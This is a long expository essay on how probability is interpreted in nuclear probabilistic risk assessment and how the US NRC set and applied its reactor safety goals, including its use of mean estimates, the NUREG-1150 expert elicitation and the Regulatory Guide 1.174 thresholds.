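One reply is to drop the claim that the frequency exists in the world. An analyst may regard a series of trials as exchangeable, meaning that the order of successes and failures does not affect its probability. De Finetti proved that if the series is infinite, the analyst's probabilities are the same as if the trials had a constant but unknown frequency and the analyst had a probability distribution over it. The analyst can then use Kaplan and Garrick's mathematics without imagining a million years of operation. Aven, who holds a version of this view, calls such a frequency a "chance" and allows one only where it makes sense to construct a large population of similar cases. He argues that a terrorist attack has no chance in this sense, though an analyst may still give it a probability.

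Thousands of similar valves make a plausible population. Reactors make a more doubtful one, because they differ from one another and the rules for them have changed. Apostolakis and Mosleh themselves told Martz and Easterling that a constant rate of core melt was a subjective assumption that needed scrutiny. A PRA partly avoids the difficulty by estimating frequencies for components and calculating the plant's frequency from them. In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), written when he was an NRC commissioner, Apostolakis contrasts this with a "global" analysis that counts whole core damage accidents. The global count includes accidents nobody thought of but combines unlike plants, while a PRA accounts for differences between plants but covers only the listed scenarios.

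### Same evidence, different numbers

Kaplan and Garrick called their level 2 definition "absolute" and "objective", although they had begun by arguing that risk depends on the observer. They reconciled the two claims using Jaynes's condition that people with the same total knowledge must assign the same probabilities. Kaplan repeated the argument in 1997 and proposed the name "evidence-based" probability. He thought words such as "belief" and "confidence" suggest something about a person's temperament, whereas "credibility" belongs to the evidence.

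The calculation for unlisted scenarios shows that this argument is weakest in its choice of prior. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for updating a prior but not for choosing one. Of two analysts who agree that they know nothing about a rate, one may use the Jeffreys prior and the other a uniform prior, and their means will differ by a factor of two. The choice hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but there is almost none on core melts.

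Analysts may even disagree about what the evidence is. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method"*, gave the example of reactor shutdown systems. The NRC found one failure in 7,908 trials, while the Electric Power Research Institute, by one of its interpretations of the same operating experience, counted no failures in 114,332 tests. With a Jeffreys prior, the failure probabilities are about 1.9 × 10^-4 and 4.4 × 10^-6 per demand, so the first is more than 40 times the second. The organisations disagreed about what counted as a failure and as a relevant test, which Bayes' theorem can't settle.

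Three Mile Island raised the same problem. Apostolakis and Mosleh thought it inappropriate to treat the accident as just another data point and asked how Martz and Easterling would turn it into objective data. Counting it as one core melt in about 440 reactor-years raises the mean of Easterling and Martz's distribution from 2.9 × 10^-4 to about 4.2 × 10^-4. Other analysts might count the partial melt as half a melt, or revise their estimates for other plants based on the operators' errors.

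Apostolakis and Mosleh therefore made a weaker claim than Jaynes. "Coherence is objectivity," they wrote, meaning that analysts are objective when they state their judgments openly and keep them consistent with one another, which people can do. They attributed their own mistake to a missed check for coherence, because they had not compared their final result with their earlier judgment that the study was off by a factor of ten. But two analysts can both be coherent and still disagree about whether a plant meets a target.

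### Probabilities of probabilities

A distribution over a probability may seem redundant if the probability already expresses uncertainty. Aven thinks it makes no sense to be uncertain about one's own degree of belief. He considers a second layer of probability meaningful only over a frequency, as in Kaplan and Garrick's scheme. Kaplan agreed that a mission to Mars, which happens once, needs only a single probability.

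Martz thought this was too narrow for PRAs that consult many experts. He asked 56 employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory for the probability that people would travel to Mars before 2050. The answers averaged 0.49, with a spike at exactly 0.5, where he supposed people were guessing, and clusters of pessimists below it and optimists above. The answers form a frequency distribution of probabilities. An analyst who predicts what a particular expert will answer has a probability distribution over a probability. Martz found both ideas meaningful, and in each case the distribution describes other people's opinions rather than the analyst's uncertainty about his own.

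The distribution over the frequency matters when there is something to learn. Martz recounts an example from Kaplan and his colleagues in which a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed and nobody knows which. An observer who thinks both equally likely gives heads a probability of one half on the next toss, the same as for an ordinary fair coin. If each coin is tossed once and comes up heads, the observer becomes certain that the trick coin will always land heads, but the probability for the fair coin stays at one half. The initial probability of heads was the same for both coins, but the distributions over the frequency of heads were entirely different. A regulator needs the distribution to judge whether more operating experience or research could change an estimate, but may not need it to decide today about a single reactor-year.

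Critics have also asked whether two layers are enough. Every distribution in a PRA assumes that the event trees and fault trees are right. Apostolakis, writing in *Science* in 1990, called these trees the analyst's "model of the world". In an example from Aven, an analyst calculates a low probability of deaths on an offshore platform by assuming that the structure will withstand a certain load, but the real structure may fail at a smaller one. Aven would report such assumptions beside the numbers. He rates an assumption's uncertainty as high if the result is sensitive to it and at least one of four conditions holds: the assumption is a strong simplification, data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the phenomenon well.

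Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) examined the position that probability is perfectly adequate for expressing uncertainty, and listed alternatives such as probability intervals and qualitative methods. An interval better reflects the uncertainty about the unlisted scenarios, for which the priors above gave values from 10^-5 to 3 × 10^-3, but it is less useful to a regulator with a target of 10^-4, because the target lies inside the interval. Kaplan saw no deficiency in the traditional ideas that would require new ones.

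### Whether an analysis can be true

The wider dispute over what probability meant in PRA lasted well beyond 1981. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) replied to criticism from Abramson in *Some Misconceptions About Misconceptions*, less than a year after their first paper appeared. Kaplan (1993) was still trying to get engineers to use "probability", "frequency" and "variability" consistently in *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties*, now for the events that follow a core melt.

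Watson (1994), in *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis*, objected to the common practice of treating the results of such analyses as measures of a physical property of the plant. In a comment on the paper, Yellman and Murray (1995) summarised him as concluding that the results are constructs of the chosen procedure, an "argument" or a "framework for the debate about safety" instead of a "representation of truth". By their account, he even suggested that competing analyses should argue for different conclusions. They thought he had overreacted to the subjectivity in any complex probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and that readers could easily conclude that such analyses were meaningless. They proposed interpreting every probability as a relative frequency and described a PRA as "a search for truth".

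Watson (1995), in *Response to Yellman & Murray's comment*, denied that his argument led to that conclusion and that he had argued for a realistic interpretation. He also rejected their claim that relative frequency is the only satisfactory theory of probability.

The two counts of shutdown failures show that each side is partly right. The NRC and the utilities' research institute had in effect produced competing analyses, and the regulator had to decide which made the better case, as Watson's view would suggest. But their disagreement was partly factual. Engineers could examine a failed relay and find out whether the same fault would have prevented a shutdown in an American reactor. Someone who regards the whole calculation as an argument still has good reason to check whether its inputs are true. On Yellman and Murray's reading, the total core damage frequency still has a true value, but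 the regulator gains no additional way to find it.

### One number for a target

Kaplan and Garrick distrusted both reducing a plant's risk to a single number and judging that number against a failure target. They argued that averaging a family of curves loses a great deal of information, and that a risk can be acceptable only in combination with its costs, its benefits and the alternatives. They wrote, "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" By this reasoning, a large risk may be worth taking for a large benefit, but a small one is unacceptable if a cheap change would remove it.

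Kaplan and Garrick preferred to show decision-makers the curves for each option with its cost and let them choose. But a regulator who has to treat a hundred plants alike needs a rule based on one number. Suppose everyone agrees that plant A has a core damage frequency of 1.54 × 10^-4, and plant B is the earlier example, with the same mean but a 90 percent probability that its frequency is 10^-4 or lower. Against a limit of 10^-4, a rule based on the mean fails both plants, while a rule based on the median fails only A.

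## The NRC's safety goals and the choice of the mean, 1979 to 1990

During the 1980s the NRC tried to state how much risk from a reactor it would accept, although Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation. The agency decided to compare its targets with the mean of an analyst's distribution instead of the median, and it did not use the targets in licensing decisions.

### An upper limit and a lower goal

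The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress left the regulator to work out what that meant, which it did through engineering rules and cautious assumptions about accidents. According to the NRC's history of the safety goals, the regulator did not directly address how safe was safe enough or quantify the remaining risk.

In a tentative answer to Congress in 1976, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It defined a serious accident as one with consequences like those of the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. On 16 May 1979, seven weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the committee recommended that the NRC consider quantitative goals. The Commission asked it to develop the idea, and in October 1980 the committee sent back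 a set of trial goals.

Each of the committee's rules on risk had two numbers, an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level that was the goal. For delayed deaths from cancer, the committee counted deaths per 10^10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor generates in about 14 months at full power. The upper limit was 10 deaths, and the goal was fewer than two. Estimates of the deaths from a coal plant's pollution for the same output ran from 10 to 200, so a reactor at its upper limit would match the lowest estimate for coal. For early deaths, the committee set both numbers five times lower. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, its risk-aversion coefficient, so that one accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as about 4,000 separate deaths.

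The committee also set a goal of 10^-4 per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel, a hundred times looser than its 1976 figure for serious accidents. It doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that fuel melts much less often than that, because of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance of a large release of radioactivity once the fuel has melted. The 10^-4 goal thus depended partly on what an analysis could demonstrate, as well as on how many accidents the public might tolerate.

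Two industry proposals of the same period reached 10^-4 per reactor-year by considering how many accidents the whole country would have. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across the expected number of reactors. At 10^-4, 300 reactors would have one every 33 years on average. Two analysts at General Atomic, a reactor company, sorted accidents by their chance of ever happening in the American nuclear programme. They gave an accident with a frequency of 10^-5 per reactor-year a 90 percent chance of never happening and one at 10^-6 a 99 percent chance, which implies a programme of about 10,000 reactor-years. At 10^-4, that programme would have one accident on average.

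These proposals also dealt with uncertainty in risk estimates. The advisory committee expected independent estimates of the same risk to differ significantly, so it applied its limits to expected values, or means, which reflect some of the uncertainty. The Atomic Industrial Forum also specified means, and it warned that a regulator who works with deliberately cautious estimates should set higher limits. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute instead wanted designers to aim far below the highest acceptable risk, so that the gap would absorb errors in the estimate.

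### Aiming points on trial

The Commission published a proposed policy in February 1982 and adopted a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial. The revised policy had two qualitative goals and several "quantitative design objectives". Two objectives limited the risk of death near a plant to 0.1 percent of the corresponding risk from other causes. Under another, a plant's chance of a large-scale core melt was normally to stay below 1 in 10,000 for each year the reactor ran. The Commission made this objective subordinate to the limits on the risk of death.

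The Commission also adopted a guideline for weighing the cost of improvements, $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation dose avoided. A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. In 1982 the Commission had planned to keep asking for improvements that were worth their cost, even at plants that already met the numerical guidelines. It dropped this plan in 1983, so a plant that met all the design objectives would face no further cost-benefit analysis.

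In the *Revised Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a marked-up draft from January 1983, the NRC's commissioners called a design objective "an aiming point for public risk reduction" and accepted that some plants might miss some objectives. They also wrote, "We are discussing acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths." They said no death from a nuclear plant would be permissible, just as a driver may take an acceptable risk without finding it acceptable to die.

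The Commission barred its staff from using the goals in licensing during the trial, and it did not allow anyone to litigate them in its hearings. It explained in the draft that risk estimates were complex and had substantial uncertainties, so there was a serious question whether anyone could verify that a specific plant met a required figure. A limit of 10^-3 or 10^-5 would have raised the same problem as 10^-4.

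During the trial the staff compared a few past regulatory decisions with the ones the goals would have suggested. The decisions mostly matched, but the match depended on how the staff applied the goals and viewed the uncertainties. That makes the comparison a weak test, since someone who can choose how to treat the uncertainty after the decisions have been made can often find agreement.

The advisory committee wanted the Commission to work toward a *mean* core melt frequency of 10^-4, and it supported a staff group's proposal to average the cancer risk over people within 10 miles of a plant instead of 50. The larger circle has 25 times the area, so most of the people in it may live far from the reactor, and their low risk would pull the average below the risk to people nearby. In March 1986 the committee still complained that it could find no appropriate guidance on how to include uncertainty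 in decisions.

### The policy statement of August 1986

The commissioners reached agreement in June 1986, shortly before the chairman, Nunzio Palladino, retired, and his successor Lando Zech signed the statement. Commissioners James Asselstine, Frederick Bernthal and Thomas Roberts concurred, though Asselstine and Bernthal attached views of their own. The statement of 4 August 1986 contains the following goals and figures:

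| Element | Content | Usual conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for individuals | Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to a person's life and health | None |
| Goal for society | The risk should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and no significant addition to other risks | None |
| Prompt deaths | For an average person within 1 mile of the site boundary, at most 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from other accidents | About 5 × 10^-7 per year |
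| Cancer deaths | For the population within 10 miles, at most 0.1 percent of the risk of cancer death from all other causes | About 2 × 10^-6 per year |
| Large release of radioactivity | A mean frequency below one in a million, proposed for the staff to examine | 10^-6 per reactor-year |

The figures in the table are 0.1 percent of American death rates, which are about five in 10,000 people a year for accidents and two in 1,000 for cancer. The Commission thought that a person living near a plant at this level of risk would have no special reason for concern. It added that a risk above 0.1 percent of these rates would not necessarily be significant.

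Nobody could check the health objectives by counting deaths. If 100,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant, about 200 of them die of cancer in an ordinary year, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 14. The cancer objective allows the plant to add one death every five years. In its 1983 draft, the Commission expected the permitted increase around a typical site to be a small fraction of the normal variation from year to year. Compliance with the health objectives can therefore only be calculated. *The Nation* (1986), a news column in the Los Angeles Times, nevertheless described the cancer objective as a limit on the number of deaths.

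The Commission left out the 1983 policy's core melt objective and cost guideline. It replaced the core melt objective with a qualitative aim, to provide reasonable assurance that no American plant would ever have a severe core damage accident. It was concerned that such an accident could erode public confidence even if it harmed nobody. The new aim is stricter than the 10^-4 objective, because a fleet that exactly meets 10^-4 may still have an accident.

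### Why the mean matters

In the 1986 statement the Commission adopted mean estimates for comparison with its quantitative objectives. It warned that regulators still had to quantify and understand the important uncertainties, so that they would know how much confidence to place in a result. Several of these uncertainties concerned things nobody had much experience of, such as how a melting core behaves, how radioactive material escapes from it, and how much pressure a containment building can withstand. Where the uncertainties were large, the Commission wanted deterministic arguments, meaning engineering reasons that do not rely on probabilities, to balance and support the calculated figures.

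One good reason to prefer the mean is that it is the analyst's probability of an accident in the next reactor-year, as Kaplan and Garrick's averaging formula shows. Another is that the means of separate risks add up to the mean of the total, which is not generally true of medians. Suppose that each of two independent accident sequences has a 40 percent chance of having a rate of 10^-4 per reactor-year and is otherwise practically impossible. The median rate of each sequence is then about zero, but there is a 64 percent chance that at least one has the 10^-4 rate, so the median of the total is 10^-4. The means are 4 × 10^-5 each and 8 × 10^-5 together. A regulator who used medians could divide a plant into many sequences and find a negligible risk in each, even if the total risk was not negligible.

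The effect of the choice on a plant near the target can be large. Suppose that three analysts study the same plant. Each reports a log-normal distribution with a median core damage frequency of 5 × 10^-5, but they differ in how uncertain they are:

| Error factor | Mean per reactor-year | Probability that the true rate is above 10^-4 | Share of the mean that comes from the highest 5 percent of rates |
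|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 × 10^-5 | 24 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10^-4 | 31 percent | 40 percent |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^-4 | 35 percent | 57 percent |

If the regulator compares medians with 10^-4, the plant passes in all three analyses with a factor of two to spare, but if it compares means, the plant passes only in the first. The mean crosses 10^-4 at an error factor of about 7. The valves, pumps and operators are the same in every row, so greater stated uncertainty is enough to move the plant past the target.

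The mean is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, though it may seem unfair to analysts who admit how uncertain they are. If each row described an equally large group of plants, and the stated uncertainty matched the actual spread of accident rates within the group, the plants in the last row would have more than three times as many accidents as those in the first, because a few of them would have very high rates.

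The last column shows a drawback of using the mean. With an error factor of 20, more than half of the mean comes from rates above 10^-3, which the analyst considers only 5 percent likely. Evidence about such rates is scarce, and analysts often choose the log-normal curve for convenience. If the analyst ruled out every rate above 10^-3 and kept the rest of the curve, the mean would fall from 2.6 × 10^-4 to 1.2 × 10^-4, while the median would change little. Whether an estimate meets a target for the mean can therefore depend mostly on the part of the distribution the analyst knows least about.

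A plant's owner can't count on lowering the mean by learning more. Suppose that new research would reveal the exact core damage frequency of the plant in the middle row. There is a 69 percent chance that the answer would be below 10^-4 and a 31 percent chance that it would be above. The average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1.3 × 10^-4. However, an analyst can lower the mean without new evidence by narrowing the distribution around the same median, so a regulator who uses means has to examine the claimed uncertainty as closely as the central estimate.

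### How 10^-4 returned

The 1986 goals were hard to apply to a plant's design because comparing a plant with the health objectives requires calculating how radioactivity would spread and how many nearby residents would evacuate in time. In May 1987 the advisory committee proposed a hierarchy with the qualitative goals at the top, followed by the health objectives, the large-release guideline, and objectives for the plant itself.

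The bottom-level objectives included a mean core melt frequency below 10^-4 "for all but a few existing plants" and less than one chance in ten of a large release if the core melts. The committee also wanted an objective for how well a company operates its plant, because the analyses of the time mainly reflected system design, but it had not worked one out. The commissioners later agreed that good operation was vital and could not be quantified in the same way, and they told the staff to treat it as a major source of uncertainty.

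The levels of the hierarchy are not quite consistent. A plant that just meets both numerical objectives at the bottom has a large-release frequency of 10^-4 × 10^-1, or 10^-5 per reactor-year, which is ten times the guideline on the level above. To meet the guideline with a core damage frequency of 10^-4, the containment would have to fail in no more than one in a hundred core damage accidents.

In its memorandum of June 1990, the Commission accepted the one-in-ten figure for new designs that evolved from existing reactors, but warned the staff not to make the containment objective so strict that it became, in effect, a new large-release guideline. It also endorsed a core damage probability of less than one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation, a figure it had omitted in 1986, as a benchmark for rules on accident prevention. The Commission did not allow the staff to impose either figure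 as a requirement in itself.

The Commission stopped work on defining a large release in June 1993, after the staff concluded that any definition would make the large-release guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The staff had first proposed defining a large release as one with the potential to cause an early death off the site. But the health objective concerns the average person within a mile of the plant, and a release that can kill one person may kill few of the others. If 1,000 people live within a mile and a release kills one of them, a release frequency of 10^-6 per year gives the average resident a risk of 10^-9 per year, which is 1/500 of the objective of 5 × 10^-7. In a 1998 review, the NRC raised the possibility of removing the guideline from the policy statement (NRC, 1998).

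The core damage figure and the containment figure then had to stand in for the health objectives. Whether they do so adequately depends on how likely an accident is to kill people living nearby. At a core damage frequency of 10^-4, a plant meets the objective for prompt deaths if a core damage accident gives the average person within a mile at most a 1 in 200 chance of dying promptly. If the containment fails in one such accident in ten, and only those accidents kill anyone, the chance may be as high as 1 in 20 when the containment fails. The advisory committee considered the two figures an adequate and easily understood surrogate.

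### Goals and adequate protection

If the NRC had defined adequate protection as a mean core damage frequency below 10^-4, the target would have had a very different legal effect. A plant must provide adequate protection to operate at all, and the NRC may weigh cost only when it considers measures beyond that level. In the example of the three analysts, the plant would have been lawful by the estimate with an error factor of 5 and unlawful by the other two. Its owner would have had to change the plant whatever the cost, or find an analyst who would assign a smaller error factor. Opponents could also have challenged every failure rate at a hearing, which the Commission had ruled out for the trial period.

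In February 1989 the advisory committee proposed an indirect connection between the safety goals and the law. A plant that complied with the regulations would count as adequately protecting the public, and the NRC would judge the regulations by whether the plants licensed under them met the goals as a class. The committee understood that the staff intended a weaker role for the goals, as an "aspirational objective" that the NRC would pursue but might not reach.

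In 1990 the Commission mostly followed the committee's division of labour, but it declined to write the connection into its policy. It called adequate protection a case-by-case finding about a particular plant and site, based on the whole body of regulations, and saw no need for a general definition. It reserved the safety goals for more general use and told the staff to set up a formal procedure for checking new regulatory proposals against them.

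A drawback of the goals is that a plant's neighbours cannot use them to judge whether it is safe enough. A plant whose calculated risk exceeds a goal may still provide adequate protection in law. The NRC can order changes beyond its existing rules if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known one is much greater than previously thought, but no numerical threshold determines when it must do so.

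Judging plants as a class also works only if their analyses don't share mistakes. In 1990 the commissioners noted that the risks estimated in a sample of plant PRAs were lower than the health objectives required. But if all the analysts left out the same kind of accident, a larger sample would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. The committee had counted "inevitable incompleteness in analysis" among the limits of the method, and advised the NRC to allow for such limits with margins in its regulations.

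Here the number is mainly a standard for judging, the fourth of the ways regulators have interpreted failure rates. This differs from the FAA's use of 10^-9 because the NRC chiefly uses the number to judge its own rules.

Choosing the mean, however, brought degrees of belief into the comparison. If 10^-4 were purely a frequency or a physical property of the reactor, an analyst's doubts would affect only confidence that a plant met the target. Under the NRC's policy, those doubts also change the value the staff compares with the target. This is easier to defend for a goal than for a legal limit, because a regulator can reasonably give more attention to a poorly understood plant but would find it harder to justify closing one merely because its analyst was candid about uncertainty.

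The policy statement never became a regulation. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a paper for the commissioners, Travers (2001), the NRC's executive director, found that the policy statement had mainly influenced the guidelines for analysing new requirements, which the staff used when deciding whether to order improvements at existing plants.

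## How the NRC has used the numbers since 1990

In 1990 the Commission ruled out using PRA objectives as licensing standards. By the end of the decade, however, its staff was comparing individual plants with the figure of 10^-4 per reactor-year when owners used a PRA to support requests to change their licences.

### Experts' beliefs in an official study

The NRC's study of five plants, *Severe Accident Risks*, is better known as NUREG-1150. Three formal peer reviews found defects in the first draft of 1987, and critics objected particularly to how its analysts had gathered expert opinion. The NRC had the analysis redone under Sandia National Laboratories and finished the final version at the end of 1990.

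The analysts needed figures for events that nobody had measured, such as the pressure at which a particular containment building would burst. The NRC's executive director, Taylor (1990), in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, sent the commissioners a review of the second draft by nine specialists, including Rasmussen and Apostolakis. They described how the project obtained such figures:

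1. The project assembled seven panels of experts from national laboratories, government, universities and industry.
2. Specialists in eliciting opinions trained the panel members.
3. Other specialists presented the technical evidence, and the panel discussed it.
4. The experts had several weeks to read, consult others and do their own calculations.
5. Each expert gave an opinion in a private session, usually as a probability distribution, and documented the reasons for it.
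6. The analysts averaged the experts' distributions, giving each expert equal weight.

A Monte Carlo calculation like the Reactor Safety Study's then gave distributions of belief over frequencies, much as Kaplan and Garrick had proposed. The study's figures for core damage from accidents that start inside the plant, which exclude fires and earthquakes, were:

| Plant | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
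|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 6.8 × 10^-6 | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 4.0 × 10^-5 | 1.3 × 10^-4 |
| Peach Bottom | 3.5 × 10^-7 | 1.9 × 10^-6 | 4.5 × 10^-6 | 1.3 × 10^-5 |
| Sequoyah | 1.2 × 10^-5 | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 5.7 × 10^-5 | 1.8 × 10^-4 |
| Grand Gulf | 1.7 × 10^-7 | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 4.0 × 10^-6 | 1.2 × 10^-5 |
| Zion | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 3.4 × 10^-4 | 8.4 × 10^-4 |

Only Zion's mean is above 10^-4. About 85 percent of that mean came from the risk that a loss of cooling water would make the seals of the main coolant pumps leak. The owner promised better seals, a more reliable water supply and better procedures, which the analysts thought would cut the mean to about 5 × 10^-5. The calculation was useful even if the total was badly wrong, because it revealed a weakness that could be repaired.

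Surry and Peach Bottom were also the two plants in the Reactor Safety Study. Surry's median had fallen by a factor of 2.6 since 1975 and Peach Bottom's by a factor of 15, which the reviewers attributed to changes at the plants and to better analysis. The stated uncertainty hardly narrowed at Surry, where the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median went from 5.8 to 5.6, and it widened at Peach Bottom, where the ratio rose from 4.5 to 6.8. The new analysts had better data, but they also included sources of uncertainty that Rasmussen's team had left out, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled.

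### What the reviewers doubted

The reviewers preferred this procedure to the usual alternative, in which analysts make the same judgments informally and often don't write them down. But they worried that another set of experts might give different answers. At Peach Bottom, most panel members thought either that a molten core would almost always melt through the steel shell of the containment or that it hardly ever would. This failure accounted for about 90 percent of the calculated deaths from accidents at the plant. When experts split in this way, the average of their probabilities is close to the share who answered yes. If three experts in five say yes, the probability is about 60 percent, and replacing one of those three with a sceptic lowers it to about 40 percent.

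One opinion also dominated an estimate of earthquake risk. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked five seismic scientists to assign weights to eight models of how ground motion weakens with distance. Four gave one model no weight, and the fifth, who had devised it, gave it full weight, so it received 20 percent of the total. According to the reviewers, this was the main reason Livermore's estimates of earthquake hazard were higher and less certain than those of the Electric Power Research Institute. The two organisations' median estimates were fairly consistent, but their means could be far apart.

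For example, if four hypothetical experts put a rate at 10^-5 per year and a fifth puts it at 10^-3, the median is 10^-5 and the mean is 2.1 × 10^-4. That mean is the right probability for someone who thinks the fifth expert has one chance in five of being correct. Weighting the experts equally assumes this, even if nobody on the panel believes it.

The reviewers found a larger discrepancy in the estimates of human error, and the panels did not deal with the choice of method for making them. At both Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf, operators have a few minutes to inject a neutron-absorbing liquid if the control rods fail to stop the reactor. One team of analysts gave Peach Bottom's operators a 2 percent chance of failing to do so. Another team, using a different method, gave Grand Gulf's operators a 0.01 percent chance, which is 200 times lower. In the documents, the reviewers found no important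 difference between the two control rooms, but they found two reasons to expect more failures at Grand Gulf, where the operators had to fetch keys and the analysts assumed that two people would be on hand instead of three.

In the review that Taylor forwarded, the specialists also noted that the study did not cover accidents that start while a reactor is shut down or at low power, sabotage, mistakes by operators who misunderstand a situation, or the quality of a plant's management. They therefore advised caution with very low estimates of core damage frequency. They had more confidence in a low estimate for large releases if it came from a moderate core damage frequency and a strong containment, because a well-designed containment protects against most kinds of core damage, including kinds the analyst may have misjudged.

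The reviewers thought that the choice between mean and median depended on the question. Engineers who want to know what is true usually look to where most expert opinion lies, which is near the median, but a safety decision should give more weight to pessimistic opinions, which favours the mean. The reviewers wanted both published. Some of the study's distributions of risk had means outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For a log-normal distribution, this happens when the error factor is above about 220, and an analyst with such a distribution is at least 95 percent sure that the true value is below the mean.

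### A policy for using PRA

In the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the Commission adopted a four-part policy:

- The agency would use PRA more in all its regulatory work, as far as methods and data allowed. PRA would complement the existing engineering rules and defence in depth, the principle that safety should never depend on a single barrier or system.
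- It would use PRA to remove requirements that were stricter than necessary, and also to support new requirements where appropriate.
- Its evaluations would be as realistic as practicable, and the supporting data would be open to the public.
- It would use the safety goals, with allowance for uncertainty, to decide whether plants in general needed new requirements.

One commenter on the draft feared that the agency would use PRA mainly to deregulate, and another feared that it would add a layer of regulation. Others worried about uncertainty. The Commission replied that every regulatory approach involves uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge "not created by PRA, but ... often exposed by it". The older rules also contained hidden judgments about probability. For example, designers did not have to plan for a rupture of the reactor vessel because regulators considered one too improbable.

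One commenter wanted to use the goals to relieve individual plants of unnecessary requirements. The Commission refused and repeated its 1990 instruction that the goals were not for specific licensing decisions. But it did allow PRA as part of the justification for such decisions, which left the staff without a standard for judging the results.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the NRC had to use the goals as the standard for individual plants, according to letters that Callan (1998) sent the commissioners in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*. In April 1997 the committee argued that there seemed to be no alternative, because the NRC licenses plants individually. It also compared the goals with adequate protection, the level of safety the law requires. Every licensed plant that complies with the rules provides adequate protection by definition, so the riskiest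 of them shows how much risk the law allows. If some licensed plants pose more risk than the goals allow, as the committee thought likely, the law is less strict than the goals. A plant with risk below the goals would then be safer than the law requires, and the NRC could use part of that margin to grant relief.

Under this argument, the legal minimum depends on whichever plant is worst, so if that plant closed, the minimum would become stricter for the others. The committee hoped to eventually replace adequate protection with a stated level of acceptable risk, but the NRC has not done so.

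### The thresholds of Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998 and last revised it in 2018. It covers changes that a plant owner requests, such as testing a pump every three months instead of every month. The owner calculates how much the change would increase the frequency of core damage and the frequency of a large early release, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave.

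| NRC's response | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the change, normally without asking for the plant's total | Below 10^-6 | Below 10^-7 |
| Considers the change if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 10^-4 for core damage and 10^-5 for large early releases | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
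| Does not normally consider the change | Above 10^-5 | Above 10^-6 |

The owner compares mean values with these thresholds. The NRC describes the boundaries as approximate, and its staff examines a request more closely as the figures approach them. The scheme resembles one the advisory committee endorsed in 1996, which had a region where an increase in risk was acceptable, one where it was unacceptable, and one where the staff needed further analysis.

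An owner who meets the thresholds has passed only one of five tests. The change must also comply with the regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption, and it must preserve defence in depth and adequate safety margins. Afterwards the owner must monitor the affected equipment to check that it performs as the analysis assumed.

An estimate of a change in risk can be more reliable than an estimate of the total risk. If an analyst overestimates how often pipes break, and the pump plays no part in those accidents, the error is the same before and after the change and cancels. Errors about the pump do not cancel, and neither does the omission of an accident in which the pump would have mattered.

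Before it issued the guide, the NRC had already relied on other evidence despite a favourable risk estimate. In 1997 Westinghouse wanted approval for its AP600 reactor without a containment spray, a system that washes radioactive particles out of the air. It argued that the design met the safety goals and needed no further systems. The NRC staff wanted a spray because nobody could be sure how well the particles would settle without one. The advisory committee supported the staff, noting that Westinghouse had not addressed the relevant uncertainties. It added that the decision would have been fairly straightforward if all the uncertainties had been quantified, but a large part had not been.

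### When two parts share an unknown rate

In one common calculation, an analyst can cross a threshold just by handling uncertainty correctly. Suppose that a plant loses its normal water supply once every two years, and that either of two identical backup pumps can replace it. Each pump's mean probability of failing to start is 10^-3. The pumps have separate power supplies and no common-cause failures. It is tempting to multiply the means:

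0.5 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 5 × 10^-7 per reactor-year

The result is too low because the analyst doesn't know the pumps' failure probability. Both pumps are the same model, so if that model is worse than the analyst thinks, both are worse. Suppose the model is equally likely to be one that never fails or one that fails twice in 1,000 starts. The mean failure probability is 10^-3, but the probability that both pumps fail is ½ × (2 × 10^-3)^2, or 2 × 10^-6, which is twice the square of the mean.

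The gap is wider for a log-normal distribution. If r is the unknown probability and s is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, then

mean of r² = (mean of r)² × e^(s²)

With an error factor of 10, s is 1.40 and the multiplier is 7.1, so the frequency of losing all water is 3.5 × 10^-6 per reactor-year, not 5 × 10^-7. If a proposed change would add this accident to the plant's list, the owner must also show that the plant's total is below 10^-4, because the correct figure is above 10^-6. This step would not be required at the incorrect figure, which is below 10^-6.

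| Error factor | Two identical parts: true mean ÷ product of means |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 72 |

The multiplier increases quickly with the number of parts, and is about 360 for three identical parts with an error factor of 10. Multiplying the means is therefore most misleading for highly redundant systems, whose calculated frequencies are low because of that multiplication.

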